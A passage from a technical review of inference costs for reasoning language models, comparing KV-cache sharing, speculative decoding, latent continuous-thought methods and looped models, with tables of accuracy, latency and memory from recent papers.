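In *ReasonCache*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) share cache entries between similar parts of a chain instead of deleting them. They found that 15% to 40% of reasoning steps used much the same words as an earlier step, often because the model was checking its work or repeating earlier reasoning. Their system compares the words of each new step with those of earlier steps. For mathematics and code, it also checks that the expressions have the same structure, so that $2x+5$ doesn't match $2x-5$. It then compares the corresponding cache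 blocks numerically and, if they are close enough, keeps one copy for both.

Average throughput rose by 43% to 59% across three models, and average accuracy fell by one to two percentage points. Sharing random blocks gave nearly the same throughput but cut accuracy roughly in half, so accuracy depends on the matching. Cutting every cache by 22% makes room for only about 28% more requests, so part of the throughput gain must come from something else, perhaps fewer interruptions on a full server.

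### Drafting tokens and checking them together

In speculative decoding, the large model checks the small model's $k$ drafted tokens by computing its own probabilities at every position in one pass. The server accepts the drafted tokens before the first one that fails a test. Decoding then resumes from that token, as *DREAM-R* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, explains.

If each drafted token passes with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, one pass of the large model yields on average

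$$1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^k = \frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens, including the one that the large model supplies itself. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 4$, this comes to 3.36.

When the large model always picks its most probable token, the server accepts a drafted token only if it matches that token. When the large model samples at random, the server accepts a drafted token $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$, where $p$ is the large model's probability and $q$ the small model's. After a rejection, it samples a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p - q)$. The output then has exactly the same distribution as output from the large model alone, so in theory the method does not reduce accuracy.

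Both tests rely on a finite vocabulary. Two continuous thoughts, each made of thousands of numbers, will practically never be equal, and a model like Coconut computes one vector without assigning probabilities to alternatives. A server could accept a drafted vector that is close enough, but the error would feed into every later thought, and the server could no longer guarantee the same answer as it would give without drafting.

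For written chains, speculative decoding should help even on a busy server. In the earlier example with 64 requests, reading memory takes 14.8 milliseconds per step. Checking five positions per request instead of one raises the arithmetic time to only about 5 milliseconds, still less than the time spent reading memory. At 3.36 tokens per pass, each user would wait about 35 seconds for the chain instead of 118, excluding drafting time.

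The measurements are less clear. Li and colleagues could test only n-gram matching, which drafts by copying text that followed the same words earlier, because the engines supported little else for reasoning models. Running time fell for all the model sizes they tested, but throughput also fell significantly, and users waited longer for the first visible word. In their abstract, they mention only an improvement in efficiency. The drop in throughput is strange, because finishing the same tokens sooner should raise it.

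*LoopSpec* (2026) reports much larger gains for looped Ouro models that write chains of thought. Decoding was up to 2.95 times as fast as the same models' ordinary decoding on mathematics benchmarks, and up to 2.83 times as fast with random sampling. The method needs no training and was up to 1.7 times as fast as DFlash, a drafting method that needs training. These figures are best cases, and they don't show how much an unlooped model would gain.

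*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a system that uses the answer the model would give after only part of its chain as a draft. When the full chain leads to much the same answer, the server can accept long stretches of the draft. This should shorten the wait for the answer more than the wait for the reasoning.

### How many tokens a correct answer takes

Shorter chains are cheaper to generate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens that 25 models generated on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles in which a long list of statements changes facts about several people. The paper measures efficiency as correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens. The table presents the same information as tokens per correct answer for four commercial models from 2025, calculated by dividing each model's average output by its accuracy.

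| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 89% | 5,869 | 6,600 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 92% | 6,897 | 7,500 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 76% | 6,232 | 8,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 75% | 14,416 | 19,200 |

Relative to the work each puzzle required, the wordiest of the 25 models wrote about nine times as much as the tersest. But wordiness wasn't the only reason for low efficiency. Many models finished their chains at a moderate length but gave wrong answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro often reached the shared limit of 32,768 tokens. Shorter reasoning, latent or written, doesn't help a model that reaches the wrong answer. Kaiser and colleagues also warn that tokens don't measure total compute, and that ranking models by elapsed time or accelerator hours gives a different order.

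Training for brevity probably explains some of the difference between models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which used models available in mid-2025, found that open models generally needed 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. Newer closed models also wrote less than their predecessors, which Nous Research attributes to cost, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models wrote more.

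On one competition problem, DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens, about 12 times the 268 averaged by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. gpt-oss-120b used clipped but legible phrases and repeated fewer checks. The ratio is only a rough guide to how much training can shorten a chain, because the two models differ in many other ways and the comparison covers a single problem.

More controlled experiments on small models show that shortening the chain can reduce accuracy. In *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to write only brief drafts of its steps. On GSM8K, this cut output from 299 tokens to 51 and made the model 5.6 times as fast, but accuracy fell from 91.4% to 67.9%. On science questions, the model ran 8.4 times as fast and lost less than two points of accuracy, so it had needed little of what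 those chains contained. They also tested TokenSkip, which trains a model to leave out less important tokens. The same model solved 68.1% of GSM8K with a target of 40% of the original length, and 52.6% with a target of 10%.

Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding notes from similar solved problems to the prompt. This moves part of the reasoning from decode to prefill, where each token takes far less time. GSM8K accuracy rose to 89.3%, but the model's outputs became longer again and the speedup fell to 1.49 times. That speedup excludes the time spent choosing the notes, about 0.7 seconds, which is more than half of the time saved.

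### Which savings carry over to latent reasoning

Weight quantization should help any latent method, and a looped model would save bytes in every loop. But the risk to accuracy may be greater than with written chains, because a continuous thought passes small numerical errors on to the next step. Choosing a token usually removes these errors, since a slightly wrong vector usually leads to the same word.

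Evicting cache entries saves almost no memory in a model that uses six continuous thoughts, because they add only six entries. It could save more in a looped model that still writes a long chain, because the plain design stores separate entries for each loop. ThinKV's method could in principle work in such a model, since it measures attention instead of comparing words, but it would need new thresholds. ReasonCache needs text for its first comparison, so it would need a different filter to work on vectors.

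Exact speculative decoding works only for tokens. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts can still use it for the answer, and *LoopSpec* shows that a looped model can also use it for the chain.

Training for brevity competes with latent reasoning, since both remove the same tokens. Suppose the 8,000-token chain in the earlier example shrank as much as in the Nous Research comparison, to about 690 tokens, and speculative decoding yielded 3.36 tokens per pass. One user would then wait about 1.4 seconds for the reasoning and the answer, compared with 0.5 seconds for six continuous thoughts and an answer with the same speculative decoding. Latent reasoning would be about 3 times as fast, instead of 27 times. This estimate favors text by assuming that drafting takes no time and that the shorter chain is just as accurate, but it also assumes, in favor of latent reasoning, that six vectors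 can replace the whole chain.

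## Experiments that replace written steps with continuous thoughts

The estimates above assume that a few internal vectors can replace a written chain of thought. Researchers usually test this by fine-tuning two copies of a small open model, one to write out its steps and one to compute them internally, and comparing their accuracy and speed.

Four studies from 2026 report both accuracy and elapsed time. Ouali and colleagues timed several latent methods on school arithmetic, including their own, FLaRe, which refines vectors from noise. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues) used similar problems, along with questions that combine two facts. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues) tested short programming tasks. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues) tested models that can search the web and run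 code.

In the table, the speedup is the time a full answer takes with a written chain divided by the time it takes with the latent method.

| Method | Model and task | Written chain | Hardware | Latent accuracy | Written accuracy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Llama 3.2 1B, school arithmetic | 24 tokens | RTX 3090, one question at a time | 36.0% | 59.3% | 2.6 |
| CODI | Same | Same | Same | 55.6% | 59.3% | 2.0 |
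| PCCoT | Same | Same | Same | 54.1% | 59.3% | 3.9 |
| FLaRe, two rounds | Same | Same | Same | 57.4% | 59.3% | 3.9 |
| Thinking States | Qwen2.5 1.5B, school arithmetic | A few equations | A100 | 42.2% | 60.5% | 2.7 |
| Thinking States | Qwen2.5 1.5B, two-fact questions | Short | A100 | 54.9% | 54.8% | 1.2 |
| LLoCoT | Qwen3 1.7B, short programs | 81 tokens | H100, one prompt at a time | 63.6% | 63.2% | 1.3 |
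| HybridAgent | Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | About 2,000 tokens | H100 | 84.6% | 82.8% | 1.8–2.6 |

The last row gives the range of speedups across models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It is the only row with a long chain of thought, and HybridAgent still writes more than half of its steps as text.

### Short chains in school arithmetic

The written chains in Ouali and colleagues' test are short because the training data reduce each GSM8K solution to bare equations, such as 600 × 30 / 100 = 180. Each answer is a single number. The model took 267 milliseconds per question with a written chain. Without any reasoning, it took 40 milliseconds and solved 30.3% of the questions. A latent method could therefore save at most 227 milliseconds per question.

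Coconut and CODI both generate six continuous thoughts in sequence. Coconut trains them by gradually removing written steps, while CODI uses distillation, which pushes the model's internal vectors toward those of a version that writes out the chain. Distillation works much better, reaching 94% of the written chain's accuracy compared with 61% for Coconut.

These timings also confirm that a continuous thought takes about as long as a written token. Coconut took 64 milliseconds longer than answering directly, or about 11 milliseconds per thought, compared with 9.7 milliseconds per written token.

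PCCoT, the parallel method from Wu and colleagues, needed only three passes to update its 24 vectors. This made it almost twice as fast as CODI, and it was nearly as accurate. FLaRe matched PCCoT's speed with two rounds of refinement on eight vectors. Each round takes two passes, one with the question and one without it, and the model uses the difference between their outputs to steer the result toward the question.

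Both parallel methods do more arithmetic than the chain they replace. PCCoT makes three passes over 24 vectors, which is 72 token computations, and FLaRe makes four passes over eight vectors, which is 32. The written chain takes 24. The extra arithmetic hardly matters with one user, but on a full server with contexts this short, PCCoT might take more server time per question than writing out the chain. CODI and Coconut would keep their advantage, since their six thoughts take only six token computations.

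FLaRe's accuracy relative to written reasoning depends on which written model is used for comparison. Ouali and colleagues used a published model for the timing test, but for their main results they trained their own, which scored 62.5%. FLaRe with two rounds reaches 92% of that model's accuracy, compared with 97% of the published model's. FLaRe also trained on 216,000 additional solutions and 100,000 additional questions, so some of its accuracy may come from the extra data.

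The gap was larger in a model with 3 billion parameters, where FLaRe scored 65.2% using all 20 rounds and the written chain scored 72.4%. With 20 rounds, even the 1-billion-parameter version took 461 milliseconds per question, 1.7 times as long as writing out the chain.

Coconut's results vary more from one task to another. In Hao and colleagues' original tests, GPT-2 solved 34.1% of GSM8K problems with Coconut and 42.9% with a written chain. But on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require planning, it scored 97.0% with Coconut and 77.5% with a written chain. This fits Xu and Sato's theory, since a puzzle that requires exploring several paths has more parallel structure than a short calculation.

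Amos and colleagues found no benefit from Coconut when they used it to train Qwen2.5 1.5B on arithmetic. With Coconut, the model solved 32.7% of the problems. When trained to answer without reasoning, it solved 34.1% and was nearly twice as fast.

### Why token counts are misleading

Papers on latent reasoning often measure efficiency by the number of tokens generated. Amos and colleagues measured elapsed time instead, because their method, Thinking States, generates tokens that take much less computation than usual.

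A model with Thinking States reasons while it reads the prompt. It processes the text in small chunks, and after each chunk an extra single-layer block can write a short thought in ordinary words. Another small block compresses this thought into a fixed number of vectors, which the model adds to the input for the next chunk. Each thought token passes through only one layer when it is generated, while an ordinary token passes through 28. The thoughts never enter the context, so they don't enlarge the main model's cache.

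Processing the prompt chunk by chunk would slow down prefill, so the model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, as if no chunk needed a thought. If it then produces a thought after some chunk, it keeps everything up to that point and processes the rest again. A prompt that leads to three thoughts takes four passes. This gives exactly the same result as processing chunk by chunk, and it adds little computation if thoughts are rare.

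On arithmetic, Thinking States was 2.7 times as fast as a written chain but 18 percentage points less accurate. Part of the gap comes from the order of the text. In many problems, the question appears only in the last sentence, after the model has started calculating and may have worked out the wrong quantity. Putting the question first raised accuracy from 42.2% to 48.7% without further training.

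Thinking States did much better than a written chain of thought on a task in which each step follows directly from the text read so far. The model has to say which side of a coin is up after a series of operations that may or may not flip it. Amos and colleagues trained a model with 500 million parameters on at most 10 operations and tested it on 10 to 100. The Thinking States version was right 98.4% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the version with a written chain. All the models had learned the training lengths perfectly, so the difference reflects how well each method extends to longer problems.

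Some latent methods take longer than writing a chain of thought, even though they generate no reasoning text. Like FLaRe, LaDiR refines vectors from noise, but it uses a separate block for each reasoning step and must finish each block before starting the next. Ouali and colleagues estimate that it makes about 130 sequential passes on an average GSM8K question, which would take about 1.5 seconds, 5.5 times as long as writing the chain. Their version of LaDiR also solved only 40.6% of the questions.

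### When most of the time goes to the answer

LLoCoT makes the reasoning phase far shorter than in any of the arithmetic tests, but the user waits only a little less. Before it answers, the model runs all 28 layers twice over 64 internal vectors, which Grau García and colleagues call slots. It then writes the answer as ordinary text, without looping as a looped language model would.

During training, a separate network compresses each written chain into 64 vectors, and the model learns to predict them from the prompt. The compressing network isn't needed after training. Grau García and colleagues also tested NF-CoT, an earlier method that uses the same kind of training target but generates the 64 vectors one at a time.

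| Average per prompt | Written chain | NF-CoT | LLoCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning phase | 2.47 s | 1.98 s | 0.06 s |
| Time to first answer token | 3.17 s | 2.01 s | 0.09 s |
| Total time | 15.16 s | 13.73 s | 11.47 s |
| Passes for reasoning | 81.5 | 64 | 2 |
| Passes in total | 514 | 457 | 403 |
| Operations (trillions) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Peak memory | 3.3 GiB | 6.3 GiB | 6.3 GiB |

The reasoning phase was about 40 times as fast as with a written chain, but the total time fell by only 24%. Writing the answer took more than 11 seconds with either method. If reasoning takes up a fraction $f$ of the total time and a new method makes that part $s$ times as fast, the whole request becomes faster by a factor of

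$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Here, the time before the first answer token was 21% of the total, so even if reasoning took no time, the speedup could not exceed $1/0.79$, or 1.27. LLoCoT's measured speedup was slightly higher, at 1.32, because its answers were also somewhat shorter. The same limit explains why leaving out the reasoning entirely made the model only 1.9 times as fast on the two-fact questions in Amos and colleagues' test.

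A user who reads the answer as it appears may care more about the wait before it begins, which dropped from about three seconds to a tenth of a second. But 0.70 of those three seconds came between the end of the written chain and the start of the answer. An ordinary server shouldn't need such a pause, because it already has the chain in its cache.

NF-CoT saved little time because each of its 64 vectors took about 30 milliseconds, as long as a written token. An H100 can read the model's 3.4 GB of weights in about 1 millisecond, so software overhead probably took up nearly all of each pass. A production engine would remove much of this overhead for all three methods and could shrink LLoCoT's saving from 3.7 seconds to a fraction of a second.

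For a provider, the results on computation and memory are less favorable than those on time. Two passes over 64 slots take 128 token computations, compared with 81 for the written chain, and Grau García and colleagues estimate 1.6 times as many operations per request. Peak memory nearly doubled, rising by 3 GiB, about the size of a second copy of the model's weights. This increase would matter less in a large batch if it doesn't grow with the number of requests.

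According to the paper's abstract, LLoCoT also raises throughput by 9.2%. If throughput here means completed requests, this doesn't match the paper's own timings, which imply that a server handling one request at a time would complete 32% more.

The accuracy results suggest that these programming tasks hardly needed reasoning. Grau García and colleagues averaged four scores from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. The model with a written chain scored 63.2%, LLoCoT 63.6%, and a model trained to give only the answer 62.7%. Sampling error on each benchmark was about one point, so the three models performed about equally well. The number of loops also made little difference in a simpler version of the method, where accuracy was 62.9% with one loop, 63.2% with three and 61.7% with eight.

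The timing test leaves out the answer-only model, which would be the most useful comparison for time and computation. If that model's answers were as long as LLoCoT's, it would finish in about the same time with less computation. The test does include the original model before fine-tuning, which took 22.6 seconds because it generated much more text.

### Whether the model uses its thoughts

Some latent models may learn to answer directly from the question and make little use of their continuous thoughts. The provider could then save more money by leaving out the forward passes that produce those thoughts.

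Ouali and colleagues tested whether models rely on their thoughts by changing one number in a question so that its correct answer changed too. They ran the model on the changed question, inserted the resulting thought into the original question, and checked which answer the model gave. A model that relies on its thoughts should give the answer to the changed question. Over 824 such pairs, the model with a written chain did so 97% of the time, compared with 37% for FLaRe, 32% for CODI, 28% for PCCoT and 7% for Coconut.

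These rates understate how much the latent models rely on their thoughts, because the inserted thought was often wrong. Among pairs where the model could answer both questions correctly on its own, the rate rose to 76% for FLaRe and 68% for CODI, but only to 19% for Coconut. Coconut's thoughts therefore seem to have little effect on its answers in this task, which would explain why it scored close to a model that doesn't reason.

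In two studies, extra latent computation improved accuracy by a few points at most and sometimes reduced it, although one would expect more thoughts to help with harder questions if they worked like written steps. Amos and colleagues trained versions of Coconut with 6 to 21 thoughts. Accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while the speedup over the written chain fell from 3.1 times to 1.4 times. Ouali and colleagues tested models with more computation than they had used in training. CODI lost about a point with twice as many thoughts, and PCCoT fell from 54.1% to 42.8% when it made 12 passes instead of three. FLaRe gained 2.4 points between one round and 20, with 1.8 of those points gained by the fifth round.

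Long sequences of continuous thoughts are also slow to train. With a written chain, the correct tokens are known in advance, so the model can learn from all of them in one parallel pass. In methods like Coconut, a continuous thought has no known correct value, so the training program has to generate the thoughts in order and then trace the error in the answer back through every step. Amos and colleagues found that this made training about 10 times as slow at 10 steps. Thinking States avoids the problem because its thoughts start out as text, and its training time stayed nearly constant as the number of steps grew.

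### Several attempts at once

A provider can also generate several solutions and pick one. This suits short latent chains because the attempts can run in one batch and share each read of the weights. On an idle accelerator, 32 attempts of six thoughts each might take little longer than a single attempt. On a busy server, they would take up 192 token computations, still far fewer than a long written chain requires.

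A model that writes its reasoning produces different attempts when the server samples different tokens. Coconut and CODI always produce the same thoughts for the same question, so *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) added randomness by either switching off random parts of the network or adding noise to each thought. It then counted how many questions had at least one correct attempt.

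The benefit of repeated attempts varied widely between models. Latent-SFT, based on Llama 3.2 1B, solved 44.5% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt without randomness, and 64.9% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. The score of Render-of-Thought, a model with 4 billion parameters, rose only from 20.3% to 22.0% on the harder MATH-500.

A user needs one answer, however, so the server has to choose among the attempts. With text, it can rank them by their token probabilities, but continuous thoughts have none. You et al. trained an additional model to score them. With eight attempts, choosing the one with the highest score gave 35.4% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 33.6% for a simple majority vote. The scoring model is as large as the reasoning model, so evaluating the attempts uses up part of the saving.

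Ouali and colleagues had less success with noise. They limited it to levels that barely reduced the accuracy of a single attempt. With Coconut, CODI and PCCoT, making 16 attempts per question then raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer by at most five percentage points, and majority voting never beat the ordinary single answer. FLaRe already starts from random noise, so its attempts differed more. Its share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 59.1% to 66.2%, but majority voting scored 58.2%, slightly below a single attempt.

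### Longer chains and tool use

Written chains use the most compute on difficult problems, where latent methods have so far performed worst. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B, a much larger model than the one used in the arithmetic tests, with Coconut. The resulting model scored 61.2% on MATH-500, while the same model trained on written solutions scored 83.8%. On the 2025 AIME competition, they scored 16.3% and 30.8%, respectively.

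Their own system, HybridAgent, keeps part of the reasoning as text. The model writes normally until it generates a special token that starts the latent phase. A small adapter then turns each output vector into the next input. After every latent step, the model compares the new vector with the vector of every token in its vocabulary, and it returns to writing when the closest match is the token that ends the phase. It calls tools only in text, and it keeps the cache entries from both text and latent steps so that later turns can use them.

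Zou and colleagues first trained the model on 54,000 examples that mix the two kinds of steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The resulting models were at least as accurate as text agents trained with two common reinforcement-learning methods. With 14 billion parameters, HybridAgent scored 88.2% on MATH-500 and 43.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 87.4% and 42.1% for the better text agent.

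HybridAgent also reduced the total number of steps, written and latent, by 36% to 55% depending on model size, compared with text agents that generated about 2,000 tokens per problem. In the smallest model, 29% of the remaining steps were latent. Zou and colleagues report that inference was 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast, with 2.1 as a representative figure, and that cost fell by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. The 3.7-fold reduction is the largest reported, so it doesn't correspond to the representative speedup of 2.1. Cost also fell by more than running time did, so it can't simply be each request's running time multiplied by an hourly rate.

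It's less clear that the savings come from reasoning in vectors. As in Coconut, a latent step takes almost as much computation as a written one, because comparing each vector with the whole vocabulary is about as much work as choosing a token. The time saved must come mainly from taking fewer steps, which a text model could also learn to do.

An experiment by Zou and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced every latent vector with that of the nearest token in the vocabulary, which is close to making the model reason in words again. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell only from 84.6% to 82.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 88.2% to 87.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. When they used latent vectors from a different problem instead, accuracy fell below 50%, so the model depends on what its latent steps contain. Most of that content apparently fits into ordinary tokens, which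 is perhaps unsurprising because the first stage of training pushes each latent vector toward the vector of the written token it replaces.

A text agent trained to be equally brief might therefore save nearly as much while keeping its reasoning readable. Zou and colleagues didn't include one among their baselines. They did block the latent phase in the finished model, which lowered accuracy to 80.4% and 78.8%, but a model trained to switch between two modes is likely to do worse when it can use only one.

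Chains of 2,000 tokens are also short for competition mathematics. R1-Qwen-14B, a model of the same size trained to write much longer chains, scored 65.8% on AIME in Liu and colleagues' tests, compared with HybridAgent's 43.3%. The two tests may have used problems from different years, however. None of these studies took a model that needs 8,000 written tokens and matched its accuracy with a few continuous thoughts, so the 27-fold reduction in waiting time calculated earlier for that case is still hypothetical.

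## Measurements of looped models: latency and cache memory

Unlike continuous thoughts, loops make every token more expensive, and the provider recovers the expense only if the model writes fewer tokens or answers more questions correctly:

$$\text{cost per solved problem} = \frac{\text{cost per token} \times \text{tokens per attempt}}{\text{share of attempts that succeed}}$$

Most measurements of looped models cover the cost per token and the success rate, but leave out the number of tokens.

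### A small looped model against a larger unlooped one

Ouro is a family of open looped models that run all their layers four times. In *FlashLoop*, Yang and Liu (2026) compared the 2.6-billion-parameter version to Llama 3.1 8B, using a prompt of about 32,000 tokens on an A100.

| | Ouro-2.6B, four loops | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers run per token | 192 | 32 |
| Prefill time | 27 s | 3 s |
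| KV cache | 48 GiB | 4 GiB |
| GSM8K | 81.8% | 78.2% |
| MATH-500 | 52.2% | 52.9% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 79.5% | 82.0% |

The two models score about the same on these tests. But *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports 90.9% on MATH-500 for the same Ouro model, so the match depends on the test procedure.

Ouro has a third of Llama's parameters but twelve times its cache. Looping explains only a factor of 4. Ouro also has 48 layers to Llama's 32, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per key instead of 1,024, because Ouro's attention heads don't share keys and values, whereas Llama's do. A designer could remove that last factor of 2 by having the heads share them, while keeping the loops.

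Ouro's prefill takes nine times as long as Llama's on this prompt, but it requires only about twice as much arithmetic, counting both the weights and attention. Less optimized software may account for much of the gap.

During decoding, Ouro reads more memory per step than Llama, and the difference grows with the context. With a short context, each step reads about 21 GB for Ouro, which fetches its weights four times, and 16 GB for Llama. At 32,000 tokens, the cache raises these totals to about 72 GB and 20 GB. An 80 GB card would have room for one request of that length with Ouro and 14 with Llama.

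*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a cache size of 768 KiB per token for the smaller Ouro-1.4B. Cache reads exceed weight reads once a batch holds about 12,800 tokens in total, or 200 per request in a batch of 64. The unlooped 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example reaches that point at about 122,000 tokens. In *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026), a looped model serving a single sequence took 13.6 milliseconds per step with 1,000 tokens of context and 49.3 milliseconds with 16,000.

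Running fewer loops would reduce latency and cache memory in proportion, and the fourth loop may not be worth running. On AIME 2024, the version of Ouro-2.6B that writes long chains solved 52.0% of the problems with two loops, 70.3% with three and 64.7% with four. If the chains were equally long, four loops would use a third more time and memory per token than three, and 45% more per solved problem. Two loops would use the least per solved problem, about 10% less than three, but would solve far fewer problems.

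### Where the keys and values of each loop go

Suppose a model with four loops has processed three tokens. Each number in the table is the loop that produced the keys and values in that cache slot. In the last row, the model stopped processing token 2 after two loops because the token was easy.

| Layout | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Slots per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slot per loop | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 |
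| One slot shared by all loops | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Last state copied into skipped slots | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 |

One slot per loop is the plain design described earlier. It matches how the model learned to work, and it takes the most memory.

A shared slot cuts the memory to a quarter, but most loops then read keys and values that a different loop computed. It also saves less time than memory, because a plain looped model runs its loops one after another and rereads the shared slot in each one, so the accelerator moves as many bytes per step as before.

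Copying saves the arithmetic of the two loops that token 2 skipped, at the price of giving later tokens an approximation of its third and fourth states. It doesn't save memory, because the server still keeps four slots for every token. (Batching tokens that leave at different times is a separate scheduling problem.)

Ouro's developers tested the shared slot on Ouro-1.4B without retraining it. Keeping only the last loop's entries left GSM8K accuracy almost unchanged, at 78.9%, and lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 82.4% to 80.4%. Keeping only the first loop's entries reduced accuracy to 18.7% on GSM8K and 8.4% on MATH-500. Yang and Liu found somewhat larger average losses from keeping the last loop's entries, between 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points for four Ouro models.

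The developers shared slots only for tokens the model generated. Sharing them for the prompt too lowered the GSM8K score by more than ten points. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) illustrates the problem using a scheme that keeps every loop's entries for the most recent tokens and only the last loop's for older ones. Ouro-1.4B finished 23 of 24 answers with the full cache but only two with a window of 64 recent tokens, and most of the others ended in repetition. The prompts were 318 to 415 tokens long, so at least 80% of each prompt fell outside the window.

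The memory saving therefore depends on how much of the context the model wrote itself. The cache is 3.6 times smaller after a 267-token prompt and an 8,000-token chain, but only 3% smaller after an 8,000-token prompt and a 311-token answer. Sharing the last loop's slot mainly helps looped models that still write long chains.

Huginn typically runs its shared block 32 times, so Geiping and colleagues had the loops reuse a fixed number of cache slots in rotation. With $k$ slots, loop $i$ reads and writes slot $i \bmod k$. If $k = 4$, loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored, and the cache shrinks from 132 layers' worth of entries to 20. The model needed no retraining. It scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, compared with 5.63 with the full cache, though the increase is probably noise.

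Geiping and colleagues also tried early exit, letting later tokens attend to the deepest cache entry available for each earlier token, and the model scored 5.56. They explain that entries from different loops are compatible because the same weights produce the keys and values in every loop. The abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version lists cache sharing among the features that reduce compute, although it mainly reduces memory use.

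Huginn did much worse in Yang and Liu's test, which kept the entries of only one loop in four: its average over five benchmarks fell from 42.6% to 32.2%. Yang and Liu used a different storage rule and different tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a conversation score is weak evidence that sharing is harmless for reasoning.

Compressing cache entries can save memory but slow the server down. *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* tested an earlier method that stores one compact vector per token and rebuilds every loop's keys and values from it. The server has to rebuild them for the whole context at each step, so throughput was only 7% to 18% of that with the full cache.

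### Running the loops of neighboring tokens together

*Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* describes a design in which the loops no longer wait for one another. The model runs different loops for neighboring tokens in the same pass. With three loops, it works on three predictions at once:

| Newest token | Loop 1 works toward | Loop 2 works toward | Loop 3 predicts |
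|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2 | Token 5 | Token 4 | Token 3 |
| Token 3 | Token 6 | Token 5 | Token 4 |
| Token 4 | Token 7 | Token 6 | Token 5 |

The computation that predicts token 5 runs diagonally through the table. When token 2 is the newest, loop 1 processes its vector. In the next pass, loop 2 takes that result and adds the vector of token 3. One pass later, loop 3 adds the vector of token 4 and predicts token 5. Every prediction gets three loops, but the model still produces a token after each pass, and the three loops in a pass share one read of the weights.

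However, the early loops have to start before the latest tokens exist. Token 4 therefore influences the prediction of token 5 only in the final loop, whereas in a plain looped model it would go through all three loops.

ByteDance's researchers then let the later loops share the first loop's cache. Because the loops run together, one read of this cache can serve them all, which saves time as well as memory. To make up for the lost detail, each later loop also keeps its own keys and values for the last 64 tokens. A learned gate $g$, between 0 and 1, mixes the two attention results in each head:

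$$y = g\,y_{\text{local}} + (1-g)\,y_{\text{shared}}$$

After $n$ tokens, each layer holds about $n + 64(R-1)$ entries instead of $Rn$.

The researchers added these parts one at a time to a mixture-of-experts model with 680 million active parameters, trained on 150 billion tokens. They timed decoding with 5,000 tokens of context. The last column gives the estimated time per correctly solved GSM8K problem, relative to the unlooped model, at a batch size of 4. This estimate assumes that all versions write answers of the same length.

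| Version | Average of ten benchmarks | GSM8K | Time per token, batch of 4 | Time per token, batch of 64 | Cache, batch of 4 | Time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlooped | 34.7% | 22.6% | 4.8 ms | 10.9 ms | 280 MB | 1.00 |
| Two plain loops | 39.7% | 29.0% | 9.4 ms | 21.4 ms | 560 MB | 1.53 |
| Loops in parallel | 39.6% | 34.6% | 5.9 ms | 16.4 ms | 560 MB | 0.80 |
| Parallel, shared cache | 36.2% | 27.3% | 4.8 ms | 11.1 ms | 280 MB | 0.83 |
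| Parallel, shared cache, local window | 39.7% | 33.6% | 4.9 ms | 11.3 ms | 284 MB | 0.69 |
| Same design, three loops | 40.8% | 39.3% | 5.0 ms | Not given | 287 MB | 0.60 |

Sharing the cache lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points, and the local window recovered that loss. Reusing the first loop's cache failed in Ouro but works here because this model was trained with a shared cache, so an existing looped model can't adopt the design without further training.

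Plain looping nearly doubles the time per token, so it takes more time per solved problem than the unlooped model despite a better GSM8K score. The parallel version takes 2% longer per token than the unlooped model but about 31% less time per solved problem. Part of that gain comes from training, since the looped versions were trained on the same tokens with about twice the computation.

The researchers also compared a two-loop model with 1.7 billion active parameters to an unlooped model with 2.5 billion. Average accuracy was similar, at 62.6% for the looped model and 62.1% for the unlooped one. The looped model had about 30% lower latency and, with a third fewer layers, a cache two-thirds the size. But it solved only 43.5% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 48.6% for the unlooped model. On such problems, the latency saving falls from 30% per token to about 22% per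 solved problem, again assuming outputs of equal length. The looped model also does about 36% more arithmetic per token, which would take extra time on a compute-bound server.

### Skipping updates in the later loops

Yang and Liu's FlashLoop speeds up existing looped models without retraining them. It relies on what they call a lazy-update pattern, in which the internal vectors of most tokens barely change after the first few loops.

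During prefill, FlashLoop runs the first two loops of Ouro-1.4B for every token. It then ranks the tokens by how much the previous loop changed them,

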